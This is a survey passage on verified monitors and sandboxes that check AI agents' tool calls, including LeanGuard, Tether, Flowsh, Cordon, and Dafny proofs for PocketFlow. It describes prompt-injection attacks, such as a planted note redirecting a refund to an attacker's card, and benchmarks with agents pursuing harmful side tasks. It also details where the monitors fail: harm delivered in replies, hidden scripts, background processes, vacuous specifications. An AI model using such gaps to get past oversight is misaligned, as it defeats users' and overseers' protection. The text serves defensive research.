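A rule that requires the customer's consent is useless if the monitor relies on the model's claim that the customer consented. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) presents a monitor that takes its facts from the application's own records. The monitor is written in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

The main example for LeanGuard is a customer who wants to exchange an item in an online shop. An attacker has planted a note in a tool result, with a false claim that the customer has already approved the exchange and an instruction to send the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The agent proposes the exchange with that card. LeanGuard treats the whole call as untrusted data. An adapter written for the shop takes a snapshot of the database, checks the arguments and derives the facts that the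 policy needs, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. LeanGuard combines these facts with its own journal of earlier events. It never counts text in a tool result as evidence, so the note does not affect its decision. It denies the call because the card is not on the account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

The agent can then ask the customer to confirm on a trusted screen. The confirmation works once, and only for the exact action, arguments and database state behind what the customer saw, so approval for one exchange cannot authorize a different exchange or a repeat of the same one.

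LeanGuard's policies have three kinds of rule:

- A permit places an action in an authorized class. LeanGuard denies any action without one.
- A requirement adds an obligation, for example that the customer owns the order.
- A forbid blocks an action outright, such as exporting credentials.

Rules can refer to the past through three operators. PREVIOUS checks the last relevant event, ONCE checks whether something has ever happened, and SINCE checks whether a condition has held continuously since some event. A policy can limit each operator to a time window or to events about the same customer or order. A rule can therefore require that the agent has read the same order it is about to change.

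Let c be the context of a decision, made up of the proposed call, the evidence from the adapter and the history. For policy P, LeanGuard's decision D is:

D(c) = allow ⇔ (some permit p has p(c) true) ∧ (every requirement r has r(c) true) ∧ (every forbid f has f(c) false) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The runtime checks each call only against the rules that apply to it. A broad permit for all of the shop's tools does no harm by itself, because the runtime still denies any call that fails even one requirement.

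The last term deals with missing data. Suppose a forbid rule blocks changes to shipped orders, and the database returns no status for an order. A program that only checks whether the status is "shipped" might allow the change. LeanGuard distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and denies the call if any relevant rule produces an error. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to missing facts as well as missing permissions.

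LeanGuard also records each allowed call before the tool runs. This marks a single-use operation as used, so a simultaneous second call cannot get through as in the transfer example. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the operation succeeded, it stays marked as used, and a legitimate retry may have to wait until someone finds out what happened.

The proof connects the program that evaluates the rules to an independent definition of what a policy means, written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. Lean has checked a proof that the two agree for every policy and every history, including cases with errors. This agreement implies the soundness theorem: whenever LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula above under the independent definition. Lean checks these proofs when it builds the policy, so nothing has to be proved while the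 agent runs. Agent-C also has a soundness theorem, but its proof is on paper and concerns the published algorithm, so the implementation and the solver must still be trusted.

Two further conditions must hold before the theorem implies that an agent cannot make a forbidden change. The evidence must accurately reflect the application's state, and every consequential tool call must pass through the monitor. The adapter is therefore part of the trusted base, like the company directory in the earlier email example. The result also depends on the quality of the rules, which Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft and then corrected by hand.

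### What LeanGuard stopped, and at what cost

The team tested LeanGuard on two benchmarks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, supplied 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. DTap supplied harmless tasks and prompt-injection attacks. On τ²-bench, the team compared a bare refusal with feedback that names the broken rule and adds a hint.

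| Measure | Unguarded | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attack success | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attack success | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless task success | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |

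The 33 forbidden calls came from 28 of the 1,390 unguarded episodes. Most of these calls skipped a required earlier step or conflicted with the current state of an account or order. The true number may be higher, because replaying the recorded calls could not show whether the customer had consented. The zeros follow from LeanGuard's design, since it runs only the calls that its policy allows.

Task success fell by 3.8 points with bare refusals, a statistically significant loss, and by 1.8 points with feedback, which was not significant. Even with feedback, success on shop tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while airline and telecom tasks improved slightly, so a shop should probably expect a larger loss than the average. In a separate run with four attempts per task, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 11.9 points on shop tasks. One possible reason for the shop losses is a LeanGuard rule that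 allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

Feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same mistake less often. With feedback, agents also later carried out 48 refused actions properly, up from 34. Lean can also search for a similar call that the policy provably allows. Among 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, it found such a call for 88, usually one that would send a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded sessions, so nobody yet knows how much it would help a working agent.

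The judge model compared executed calls with the benchmark's full written policy, which the Lean rules cover only in part. It flagged some episodes by mistake. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations even though the trusted records showed that the customer's phone was abroad. Other flagged episodes broke rules that the Lean policy does not contain, such as a limit on handing customers over to a human too early. In a few cases the consent record was wrong, because the tests used another model to simulate the confirmation screen. LeanGuard's proof does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

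Sankar and colleagues also ran Progent on τ²-bench. A forbidden call took effect in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% with no monitor, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these violations depended on earlier calls or the current state, which Progent's rules cannot check directly. Progent did far better on AgentDojo, where the main danger is a call the task doesn't need. The comparison favours LeanGuard, because the Lean policy defined what counted as a violation.

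On DTap, LeanGuard used a stricter form of policy. The team wrote contracts for 199 tools that list what each can read or change, and every effect needed a grant for that exact resource. For the tests, they granted read access to the customer's own records and public data but no write access, so agents could look up a flight but not book one. In travel, finance and law, all direct attacks and all harmless tasks failed. In the medical tasks, the policy blocked even patient registration, which accounts for about half of the harmless tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard but failed with it.

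Telecom was the exception because its harmless tasks rarely require a write, so the read-only policy blocked little that the agent needed. The agent completed 75.1% of harmless tasks without the guard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the other domains, the permissions did not fit the work as well, and the policy blocked more of what the agent needed. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that a read-only policy overstates the protection that a more useful one would give. Neither test shows how well LeanGuard separates a harmful write from a legitimate one when an attacker is present, because DTap had no permitted writes and τ²-bench had no injection attacks.

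About 14% of the guarded DTap episodes received no score, often because the conversation grew too long or the benchmark's judge failed. LeanGuard blocked any call whose effects it could not determine. Almost half of these calls were general shell commands, which need other methods of analysis.

Attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard in 289 scored episodes. None of these episodes involved a permitted call that changed anything, and in 158 the agent made no permitted call. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misstated bill, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for passport details under a false pretext. Among travel and customer-service attacks that the benchmark scored only on the reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%. A monitor for tool calls gives little protection against these attacks because the reply reaches the user without a tool call.

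### Agenra's verified core and what it trusts

*Agenra* also makes its decisions in a core written in Lean, but its policies can track individual pieces of data and limit how often an agent uses a permission. In its main example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a confidential report once. The policy requires the message body to be classified as public and to come from the application's Sanitize tool, which selects the approved fields. The recipient must match the address returned by a designated directory lookup. Both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must allow the send.

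The agent refers to stored values through handles, so it cannot submit the raw report while claiming to send the summary. When a tool combines several values, the result takes the highest sensitivity among them. If the agent merges the public summary with the original report, the merged text is confidential and the core blocks it from being sent. CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, also controls data flow but places more requirements on the pipeline's design.

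For each proposed call, the core reserves one use from both sets of permissions, then checks the data's classification, its origin and any rules about history. If every check passes, the core permanently records the use before the tool runs. A failed send still counts as a use, since the message may have gone out before the error. The application can also require a reviewer to approve the exact call, and that approval no longer applies if the agent edits the summary afterwards.

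Lean has checked proofs that every allowed effect has permission from both sides, that no permission exceeds its limit, and that an argument came from the tool the policy names. These proofs assume that the core handles one call at a time, which the implementation enforces with a lock.

Permissions that run out can make a policy hard to change. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the core always uses the first permission that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission, so a legitimate task that deletes A and then B now fails. The agent can also delete A a second time, which the old policy prevented.

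*Agenra* can certify that a new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. In a test with 51 policy revisions, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that did not. The certificate does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising the limit on Alice's report from one send to two passes the check, even though it permits a second approved send.

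The paper is unusually explicit about what its proofs leave out:

| What remains trusted | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Python code around the core | Translate the policy correctly, match handles to the right values and run exactly the call that Lean checked |
| Lean's compiler and runtime | Execute the proved functions correctly |
| Tools and their descriptions | Have only the declared effects and use only the declared inputs |
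| Classifications, scanners and Sanitize | Label data correctly and remove what they are supposed to remove |
| Designated lookups | Return the right address |
| Reviewers | Approve only calls that should go ahead |
| The deployment | Protect the monitor from changes and leave no other route to the tools |

The tool descriptions need particular care. In one of the paper's experiments, the description of a batch tool omitted some of the tool's effects, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The boundary between the agent and the monitor is also weaker than the proofs might suggest, because it relies on object identity within a Python process, which does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in that process would also need a sandbox.

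## Checking what a command does

Rules about arguments work when the arguments describe the action, as a recipient's address does for an email. A shell tool's argument is a command, whose text often does not reveal which files and hosts it will touch. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in the project's Makefile. Those instructions may delete only the build folder in one project but delete the source code and its version history in another. A monitor that checks only the command cannot distinguish these cases because the text is the same.

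Commands can also start scripts that start further programs, or use variables whose values are set only at run time. LeanGuard blocked shell commands when it could not determine their effects, but a coding agent does most of its work through the shell.

Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task also had a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Six existing systems allowed the harm in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks, and those that relied on text tended to treat the two versions alike. The team's own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container that it can restore, then gives a language model a summary of the effects. Caper allowed the harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. Observing the effects helps, but the model that makes the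 decision still sometimes gets it wrong. A monitor with fixed rules could use the same observations instead.

### Running a command before allowing it

Running a command before approving it is safe only if the wrapper can undo the effects. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux tool called try that does this for files. It uses OverlayFS, a kernel feature that stacks directories and presents them as one. The real files form the lower layer and stay unchanged, while new and modified files go into an upper layer. Deleting a file leaves a marker in the upper layer that hides the original. When the program ends, the user can apply all, some or none of its changes. *Sandlock* (2026) describes an agent sandbox that can similarly commit the captured changes, discard them or keep them for later.

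Lamprou and colleagues designed try for mistakes and accidents, and they put complete mediation of actively malicious programs out of scope. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, build on its method but assume that an adversary may control every command. Their system, developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, handles a command as follows:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system.
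2. It traces the system calls of the command and the processes that the command starts, which reveals the files that each process reads, writes, renames or deletes.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records its destination and, where possible, its contents.
4. A component called Isolate translates the trace into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, copy and uploadNet, which sends a file to a host.
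5. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates the data labels after each action it allows.
6. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the file changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether can't hold network requests until the last step, because a program often needs the reply to continue. When a request arrives, the monitor checks the actions so far, and the proxy then forwards the request or drops it. If a command sent a permitted request and later broke a rule, Tether would discard the command's file changes but could not recall the request.

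System calls show that a process read one file and then wrote another, but not whether data moved between them. Isolate assumes it did. It treats the write as a copy of the file the process has read, or as a combination of all the files if the process has read several. If the process prints output, Isolate treats that as a read of those files into the agent's context. These assumptions cause some false alarms, but more lenient ones could miss a real leak.

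### The report that becomes sensitive

Tether uses a form of information-flow control in which labels record how restricted data is. The monitor keeps a state S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩, where T is the label of the agent's context, P is its privilege level and σ gives the label of each file or host. The expression a ⊑ b means that a is no more restricted than b, and a ⊔ b is the least restricted label that covers both. If the only labels are Public and Sensitive, with Public ⊑ Sensitive, then Public ⊔ Sensitive = Sensitive.

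In the main example, an agent works with a company's server inventory, which is Sensitive, and a status report, which starts as Public. The user wants the agent to upload harmless reports to GitHub but never the inventory. A simplified policy has one rule for a file f and a host h:

allow uploadNet(f, h) ⇔ σ(f) ⊑ Public

The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it and then tries to upload it again.

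| Step | Abstract action | Decision | Label update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Allow, because Public ⊑ Public | None: σ(report) = Public |
| 2 | copy(inventory, report) | Allow, because no rule forbids it | σ(report) becomes σ(inventory) ⊔ loc = Sensitive |
| 3 | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Deny, because Sensitive ⋢ Public | None: σ(report) = Sensitive |

Here loc is the label of the report's folder, which is Public. The first and third commands are identical, and only the report's label has changed. Step 2 leaves T unchanged because a copy doesn't show the agent the contents. The copy also replaces the report's old label, so copying a public template over the report would make it Public again. Appending the template would not make it Public, because Isolate treats the report's existing contents as a source.

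If the inventory is copied through other files before it reaches the report, each copy keeps the label, and the same rule still blocks the upload. Dogwood, the history-based language from AWS, does not label files. Sistla and colleagues show that its rules would need a separate pattern for each number of copies, even with the file events that Strands Box records. A broader rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a new report copied from a public template.

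The one-rule policy is too simple for real use, because an agent that has read the inventory could type its contents into a request. The policy in the experiments therefore checks the agent's context as well as the file. It uses four levels of secrecy (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret). It allows an upload to an outside host only if T ⊔ σ(f), the higher of the context's level and the file's level, is at most Internal.

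This makes the original request harder to satisfy, because the user also wanted the agent to run local checks on the inventory. Suppose a script reads the inventory and prints only that every server is present. Isolate treats this as a read, so T becomes T ⊔ Sensitive, which is Sensitive. None of the 11 actions lowers T, so the policy would block all uploads to outside hosts for the rest of the run, even uploads of a public report. The usual remedy is declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their test policy did not need it, and they write that it would be easy to add. It would also need rules about who may lower a label and when.

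### What Lean proves and what tests support

Some of Tether's proofs apply to every policy in its language. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot override an existing denial, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. The other proofs concern the 24-rule policy in the experiments. They establish seven invariants, properties that hold throughout every sequence of allowed actions:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided that the context held none at the start.
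- The agent cannot gain higher privileges after it has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data.
- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After observing sensitive, secret or untrusted data, the agent cannot use those exceptions, except for cache files.
- Secret data reaches only local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
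- The agent cannot send data to a host on the blocklist.
- If the task has a list of allowed hosts, the agent can contact only those hosts, local ones and the application's own services.

For a policy Π, a starting state S₀ and a condition "bad" that should never hold, the statement to prove is:

for every finite sequence of actions a, bad(exec(Π, S₀, a)) is false

Here exec gives the state after the monitor has processed the sequence. The proof shows by induction that the condition is false after a sequence of any length, because it is false at the start and no allowed action can make it true. A language model writes the proof or looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model.

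The fifth invariant covers the report's example. It defines data movement independently of the labels, so the proof also rules out any series of abstract actions that sends the inventory to an outside host without its label.

All of these proofs start from the abstract actions. If Isolate misses a copy, the report keeps its Public label and the monitor allows the upload, even though every theorem still holds. Only tests support the translation from system calls to abstract actions. The team generated random chains of file operations with known abstract actions, then turned them into scripts that performed those operations through various Linux mechanisms. They ran each script under Isolate and compared the decision and final labels with the expected ones. In a separate adaptive test, attack success fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. The team traced the earlier successes to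 gaps in Isolate, which the Lean proofs don't cover.

Isolate is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the kernel, the tracing tool, the file layer, the proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. The prototype blocks some Linux interfaces that can move data without using the system calls it traces. Its proxy decrypts HTTPS only for simulated test services, so checking the contents of real encrypted traffic would need more work.

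### Replaying recorded sessions

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's actions) from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. In benign trajectories the agent does only its assigned task, while in adversarial ones it also pursues a harmful side task. The team rebuilt each environment and replayed the recorded commands under Tether.

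The comparison used Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5, which now has a successor. One configuration used Auto Mode's default rules, and the other also received Tether's policy and each task's lists of allowed files and hosts.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Adversarial trajectories blocked | Benign trajectories blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
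| | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked all 344 adversarial trajectories in the test and 4.7% of the benign ones. Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of the adversarial trajectories and 9.7% of the benign ones by default, or 89.2% and 3.5% with the policy. Tether therefore stopped more attacks, but Auto Mode with the policy raised fewer false alarms overall. Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts in both configurations, as expected of a monitor that judges the command line. Its verdict on the same trajectory could also change between runs.

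Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 blocked unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 blocked requests to hosts not listed in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials correct, and some users might agree. The other 17 came from reads of sensitive or secret files, for example when an agent searched the whole disk for a word. The search program opened every file, so Tether had to treat the agent as having seen the secrets.

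The perfect score applies only to trajectories that Tether can model. The team first excluded trajectories that needed services they could not simulate or that they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether could capture and interpret.

The Tether paper estimates that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest trajectories and 22.1% of LinuxArena trajectories depend on the meaning of the content, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Tether cannot recognise these. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, whose data flows Tether does not yet follow. It can intercept these by blocking every background process and database connection, but it would then block harmless ones too, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for this stricter policy.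 The paper also does not make clear which set of trajectories the percentages describe. If they are shares of all replayable trajectories, the main test covered at most 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena.

The team also tuned the policy on the test data. A language model drafted it, and the team ran it on benchmark trajectories and revised it until the invariants held and it no longer blocked too many benign runs. They set the labels and allowed hosts for each task from its description, without using the harmful side tasks. This is a reasonable way to develop a policy, but a new set of tasks would probably produce more false alarms. Replay also cannot show whether an agent would find another way to finish its task after a denial.

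Even a 4.7% false-positive rate could be a nuisance, because attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless sessions for each attack it stopped.

### Approving exceptions

Letting a person approve exceptions can make false alarms less disruptive. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) note in *Flowsh* that the Tether paper does not describe an approval process or explain how labels persist between sessions. Their shell, developed at Microsoft, also stages file changes and sends network traffic through a proxy, but it stores each label with the file. A report that contains the inventory would therefore still be labelled confidential if the agent tried to upload it in a new conversation.

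Flowsh has one label for the whole command c. Leaving aside labels on its arguments, this is:

ℓ(c) = ℓ(context) ⊔ the labels of all files it opens ⊔ the labels of all hosts it contacts

This is coarser than Tether's method. For example, if a command writes a public summary and then opens a confidential file, Flowsh labels the summary confidential too. After a command runs, a person can approve or reject its file changes together. When the proxy blocks a network request, the agent can ask for approval and run the command again.

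Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks with an ideal approver, who rejected only actions caused by an attack. Agents completed 88.2% of runs, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. With a permissive sandbox that needed approval for every action it could not guarantee, they completed 96.1% of runs but made 6.7 requests per completed task. Without an approver, Flowsh stopped all 40 attack runs, even though the test gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the injected text reached the model. But only 58.8% of ordinary runs succeeded without an approver, which means much of the system's usefulness depends on having someone to approve exceptions.

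In small timing tests, each command took 0.4 to 1.0 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Tether may be even slower because its tracing tool, strace, is known for high overhead and slowed the team's experiments.

The two test policies also differ in what they protect against. Flowsh's policy lets confidential data leave if nothing untrusted has influenced the command, on the assumption that the agent is then following its user. This allows more useful work, but it would not stop a leak caused by the agent's own mistake. Tether's policy has no such exception. Flowsh can also run without the exception, but it then makes more approval requests.

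### Cordon: committing a whole task

Tether commits after every command, so a denial at the fifth step leaves the changes from the first four in place. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead groups all the steps of a task into one transaction, which the runtime commits or abandons as a whole. It writes file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each result came from.

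Its commit rule for a transaction X is:

commit(X) ⇒ valid(X) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon commits a task only if the task as a whole satisfies the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. The task's external effects E must also still be in the outbox, and Cordon must be able to undo its file writes W and deletions D. For example, an agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but Cordon's record connects the message to the log. If the check fails, Cordon cancels the message and discards every file change from the task. Cordon can also limit how many files a task deletes, whereas Tether's rules do not yet support counts.

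Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before any harm, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed both the workflows and the versions of the other defences, so the result is better evidence of the kinds of failure Cordon can catch than of how often it would catch them in practice. On small sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When the team approved every request, the average time for a risky workflow rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

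Cordon has no machine-checked proofs. It works at tool dispatch, so it relies on descriptions of what each tool reads and changes. It runs shell commands in a sandbox and records the files they change, but its guarantees don't cover effects it cannot observe. Holding actions until the end works better for notifications than for requests whose replies the agent needs for its next step. After Cordon releases an external action, it can record what happened and help someone compensate for it, but it cannot undo the action.

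## Proving the pipeline's own code

LeanGuard's theorem and Tether's invariants apply to monitors that check the pipeline from outside. A developer can also build the policy into the pipeline's own main loop and prove that the loop obeys it. Moon and Varshney call this containment verification. They tried it on PocketFlow, a Python framework of about 100 lines for building agent pipelines, and believe they are the first to verify an agentic framework by deductive proof.

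A PocketFlow program, called a flow, is a graph whose nodes each do one job, such as calling a model or reading a file. When a node finishes, it emits a label, and the framework's dispatch loop follows the edge with that label to the next node. PocketFlow is a convenient test case because LangChain and other large frameworks have a similar loop but many more features.

### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

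The proofs are in Dafny, a programming language whose programs contain their own specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates Dafny with a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The specification requires the result to be n(n + 1)/2. The programmer adds the invariant that the running total after i rounds is i(i + 1)/2. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends. An agent pipeline is also a loop, so the same kind of argument can show that no number of rounds leads to a forbidden action.

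The obstacle is the line that calls the model, because nobody can specify what a language model will return. Moon and Varshney declare the call as a method with no body. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
method GetActionFromLLM(c: Constants, v: Variables)
  returns (action: Action)
```

Here c holds fixed settings, such as the agent's workspace folder, and v is the pipeline's current state. The method is specified only as returning a value of type Action, so Dafny accepts a proof about the loop only if it works for every value of that type. The method is called a havoc oracle because verification tools use "havoc" to mean giving a variable an arbitrary value. A model can only choose among the values of type Action, whether it is capable, confused or following an attacker's instructions. The proof also covers a model that samples its output at random, since each run still produces some sequence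 of actions.

The type Action is a fixed list of the kinds of request an agent can make, with their arguments; PocketFlow's has four. A parser turns the model's text into an Action before the verified code takes over, and the proof assumes nothing about the parser except that it returns a value of this type. If the parser misread a request to open one file as a request to open another, the task might fail, but the guarantee would still hold because it covers both requests.

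An action is only a request, and a boundary event is what the pipeline then does to the outside world, such as reading a file or calling a tool. If the loop refuses an action, it emits an event with no effect. The policy applies to these events, so the proof covers what the loop does as well as what it records.

### Matching the code to a specification

The proof compares two state machines. One specifies safe behaviour and is short enough for a person to review. The other describes how the dispatch loop works, including its history and the conditions under which it halts. Moon and Varshney prove safety for the specification, then show that the detailed machine does only what the specification allows. This avoids dealing with all the detailed machine's bookkeeping at once, which a direct proof would require.

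This second part uses forward-simulation refinement. Both machines start in corresponding states and receive the same actions. The proof must show that whenever the detailed machine takes a step, the specification can take a corresponding step that leaves the two in corresponding states again. If this holds for every possible step, it holds for runs of any length.

In symbols, write s —a/e→ s′ if the code in state s can respond to action a with event e and move to state s′. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is allowed. For the specification, write m for a state, f for an event and P for the policy. The symbol ~ links corresponding states or events. The code refines the specification if:

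1. The starting states correspond: m₀ ~ s₀.
2. If m ~ s and s —a/e→ s′, then some f and m′ exist with m —a/f→ m′, m′ ~ s′ and f ~ e.
3. For each matched pair of steps, P(m, a, f, m′) ⇒ Π(s, a, e, s′).

Without condition 3, a careless definition of "corresponding" could pair a harmless event in the specification with a harmful one in the code.

The soundness theorem has two assumptions:

- **A1:** Every run of the specification satisfies P at every step, whatever actions it receives.
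- **A2:** The code refines the specification.

It follows that, for every run of the code, whatever chooses the actions:

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every i ≥ 0

For any run of the code, condition 1 supplies a matching start for a run of the specification, and condition 2 extends the match one step at a time, using the same actions. A1 guarantees that each step of the specification's run satisfies P, and condition 3 implies that each step of the code's run does too. Both machines must also have a response to every action in every state, so neither can get stuck on an unexpected request. Dafny has checked the whole argument for PocketFlow.

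The theorem is about events in a mathematical model. A corollary extends it to the real files and messages a user cares about. If every outside effect of the deployed system corresponds to a modelled event, then every such effect satisfies Π. Dafny cannot check the corollary's condition, which is called complete mediation.

Like other safety results, the theorem also holds for a loop that refuses everything, so only tests can show that the agent still gets its work done.

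### Two file reads under the PocketFlow policy

The PocketFlow policy has three rules. The agent may read only files under a workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps. In terms of the pipeline's recorded state v, Dafny has proved that at every point in every run:

(every path in v.read_paths starts with workspace_root) ∧ (every tool in v.tool_calls is in allowed_tools) ∧ (v.step_count ≤ max_steps)

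Suppose the workspace is /work/report/ and the agent asks for two files in turn.

| Stage | Permitted read | Refused read |
|---|---|---|
| Action from the model | Read /work/report/draft.txt | Read /home/ana/taxes.pdf |
| Check in the loop | The path starts with /work/report/ | The path does not |
| Boundary event | A read of draft.txt | An event with no effect |
| v.read_paths | Gains the path | Stays the same |
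| Matching step in the specification | A permitted read | A step with no effect |

If the model generates another request for the tax file, perhaps with a persuasive reason, the loop applies the same check, which doesn't depend on the reason. The step limit eventually ends the attempts.

The rules are weaker than they may first appear. The file rule constrains only the text of a path, so it protects other folders only if that text reliably shows where the file is. If the check compares character by character and the administrator leaves the final slash off the workspace's name, a folder called /work/report-old would also pass. The tool rule covers only the tool's name, so with send_email on the list, the theorem would hold for an email to anyone. Even a simple Progent rule can restrict the recipient. The method allows policies about arguments, but the PocketFlow policy restricts only file-path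 arguments.

### Four runs of the proof generator

Few systems have proofs like this because writing them has traditionally taken a great deal of expert labour. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification, the detailed state machine and the proof, which Dafny then checked.

The generator is itself a PocketFlow program with seven phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning and writing, though both now have successors. The generator maps the flow's graph, works out what each node takes in and returns, and writes a specification and proof for each path through the dispatch loop. It then tests the specification and runs Dafny. If a proof fails, a repair phase tries again, but it can edit only the proof file, so it cannot get the proof to pass by weakening the main theorem.

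The experiment covered two flows in four runs. One flow was a simple file-reading agent, and the other searched documents to answer questions. Dafny eventually verified every path, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds each. Writing the proofs took much more computation, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. That may be acceptable for a dispatch loop that rarely changes, but less so for a flow that developers revise every day.

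Dafny can compile verified code to Python. When the team tested the compiled loop with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, the loop recorded only permitted events. The guarantee applies to this compiled version, so a developer who installs the ordinary PocketFlow package would not get it.

These results show that the method works on a very small framework. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain, and interfaces with dozens of actions, to future work.

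### Specifications that hold for no good reason

A successful proof can also mean very little, because Dafny checks whether code meets its specification, not whether the specification is any good. A specification usually has a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that if the precondition is never true, or the postcondition is always true, every program passes. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example of such a vacuous specification, the postcondition "ensures true", which Dafny accepts for any method.

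Specifications written by language models can be nearly as empty, even when they don't look it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one for a function that should swap upper and lower case and leave other characters unchanged. The verifier accepted the specification even though it allowed any result for some inputs.

Moon and Varshney had two defences against this. One was an information barrier. The phase that writes the safety property receives a description of each node's interface and a fixed template, but not the pipeline's code. A model that has read the code might simply describe what the code already does and present this as a requirement. The other defence was a set of three gates:

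- The specification must parse and pass Dafny's type checks within 30 seconds.
- Verification must fail when the generator strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the supporting proofs.
- Verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file.

Every specification passed all three gates, including one that left a real effect unmonitored. The document-searching flow records the documents it has read in docs_read and should read only those in allowed_docs. The template had no fields for documents, and its closest match was tool_calls, with its list of allowed_tools.

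With the barrier in place, the model had to work within the template, so it treated each document read as a tool call. The specification required every new entry in tool_calls to be in allowed_tools. These names were misleading, but the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read.

Without the barrier, the model identified docs_read as a different field that had no place in the template. It wrote a specification in which tool_calls never changes. The safety property still required every entry in tool_calls to be on the allowed list, but tool_calls was always empty, so the property was true whatever the agent read. Dafny verified the property, but the proof did not limit the agent's access to documents.

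The gates did not detect this because they alter the invariant and the supporting proofs, which were sound. They do not test whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney acknowledge the gap and recommend also checking that each rule covers at least one event that can occur.

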